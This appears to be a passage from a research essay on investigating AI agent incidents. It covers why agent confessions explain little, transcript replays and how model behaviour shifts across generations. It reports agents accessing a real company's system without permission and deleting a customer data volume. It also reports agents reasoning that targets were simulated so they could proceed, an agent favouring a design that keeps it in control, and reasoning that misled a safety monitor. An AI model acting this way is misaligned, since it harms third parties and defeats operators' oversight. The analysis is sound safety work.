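Even when the number of test runs is known, it may not give a useful rate. AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 122 runs of its July 2026 security tests. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but the actions came from only ten runs, or 8%, and mostly from one agent's continuous activity. The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safety filters, and that some prompts were misconfigured.

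Developers could produce better evidence from the logs they already hold by publishing the number of sessions for each kind of work, having people check a random sample, and reporting what they find, including near misses. Customers' privacy makes this harder, but developers could report the number of failures without revealing anyone's files.

### Why "I panicked" explains very little

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the scaffold adds the question to the text and the model writes a likely continuation. The model may be able to read what the agent did, if the record is still in its context, but it has no log of the calculations that led to the choice. An angry question makes a confession more likely. People who confess to mistakes often say they panicked, and models learn from what people write, so a model could write that it panicked whether or not anything like panic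 had occurred.

PC Gamer took the PocketOS confession as proof that the agent had knowingly broken its rules, although the agent also said in the confession that it "didn't understand" what it was doing. The 698 incidents contain similar evidence. In one, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that recommended a design in which it would stay in control, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. The agent may have been agreeing with a theory the user supplied.

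Anthropic's investigation of the security exercises shows how unstable such answers can be. Anthropic paused the transcripts at various points, inserted questions, and collected many answers from the same models.

- Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to access a real company's system. When the researchers asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that it had none.
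- Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.
- An internal research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target. In 210 of those 225 it then carried on with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or reducing what it planned to do.

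In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulations, because they repeatedly said so in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than a later confession because it isn't a response to an accusation, but it can still mislead. Mythos 5 clearly treated new information as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for about 1% of its steps. But when Anthropic showed the same information one piece at a time to separate copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. The reasoning also misled an automatic monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

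An investigator should first review the agent's actions and their results without its comments, then use the comments as a source of explanations to test. For example, the investigator can use the log to test an agent's statement that it "didn't check", but not its statement that it panicked.

### Finding the cause by replaying the case

A single incident rarely shows what caused an agent's behavior. Anthropic changed Claudius's model, tools and prompts over the same months, and in the Matplotlib case it is hard to rule out hidden instructions from an operator. Outsiders seldom see a full log. Data on comparable human mistakes are also scarce. People delete databases too, which is why Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay on deletions before an agent bypassed it. Without knowing how often an engineer with the same access and deadline makes such a mistake, nobody can say whether an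 agent is riskier.

The best test is to restore the agent's context from just before its decision and run it many times, first unchanged and then with one fact, one permission or the model changed. Anthropic did this for the exercises. The replays below start from moments when Opus 4.7 was about to act against the real company it had mistaken for its target.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
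|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but evidence about permission did. With Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger signs of the real internet at one decision point raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A failure of judgment should produce this pattern in replays. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

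The replays also suggest that an agent can become less likely to follow a rule while the rule is still in its context. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before a decision, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Lemkin's code freeze could have lost much of its effect in the same way, while still in the context and without any compaction.

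Changing the setup also had a large effect. The internal research model had begun attacking other systems after its assigned target shut down. In replays where Anthropic told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of discovering the shutdown. A similar option might have helped the agent on Shlegeris's network, since its prompt made finishing difficult.

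Replaying a run can also show that the model behaved well by chance and is less careful than the run suggested. In the original run, the internal model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. Anthropic replayed up to ten further steps from that point, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

For PocketOS, a replay could start when the agent hit the login error. If the agent deleted the volume in 60 of 100 runs with nothing changed, Crane could test whether a label saying "live customer data" prevented the deletion, and whether another model would ask him first. If it deleted nothing in 100 runs, the deletion rate would probably be below 3%, and he would learn more from checking his permissions and backups than from rewriting the prompt. Showing engineers the same screen and asking what they would do next would provide the missing human comparison.

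Replays also have limits. Researchers have to simulate the replies of outside systems, and a replay that begins late in a run includes the agent's earlier mistakes. A different model given the same transcript has to continue from choices it didn't make. Which model holds back more often can also depend on the situation. At one decision point, Claude Opus 5 always held back, while Mythos 5 did so only 23% of the time. At a point in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 did in about 38% of replays. Replays also require the company to have kept the complete input, the settings and access to the same model, and the model may no longer be available by the time someone investigates.

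### Stronger models and higher stakes

Most of the cases involve models that their developers have since replaced, and later models don't follow a simple trend. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise and recorded how often each model took a severely harmful action. The rate was 21% for Opus 4.6, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, then fell to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A forecast that extended the rise across the first three models would have been far too high for the next two. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it is hard to say whether a future model might be worse again.

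The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the simulation software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only when they correctly described the situation as fake in their reasoning.

The eighteen cases cannot show how much harm agents would do where the stakes are higher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm in their data was minor or easy to repair, partly because today's agents mainly work with code and files that have backups. The same wrong guess would do more damage in a hospital's medicine orders. But a hospital would probably restrict the agent more tightly than Crane did, and the agent might or might not be more careful with patients than with a storage volume.

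Evidence about how agents behave when the stakes are high comes mostly from staged tests, such as those of Lynch and colleagues, which Anthropic describes as early warning signs, not real-world incidents. A model may behave worse in such a test in response to signs that nobody can get hurt, or better in response to signs that someone is watching.

Letting an agent work in a real setting without power to act can show some of what incidents and field experiments cannot. For example, a hospital pharmacy could have an agent draft every order for six months while the pharmacists worked as usual and nobody sent the drafts. The pharmacy would know how many orders the agent had drafted, have a record of its successes as well as its failures, and be able to compare its errors with the pharmacists'. It would not learn how the agent responds after one of its own orders has gone wrong, because none would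 be sent.
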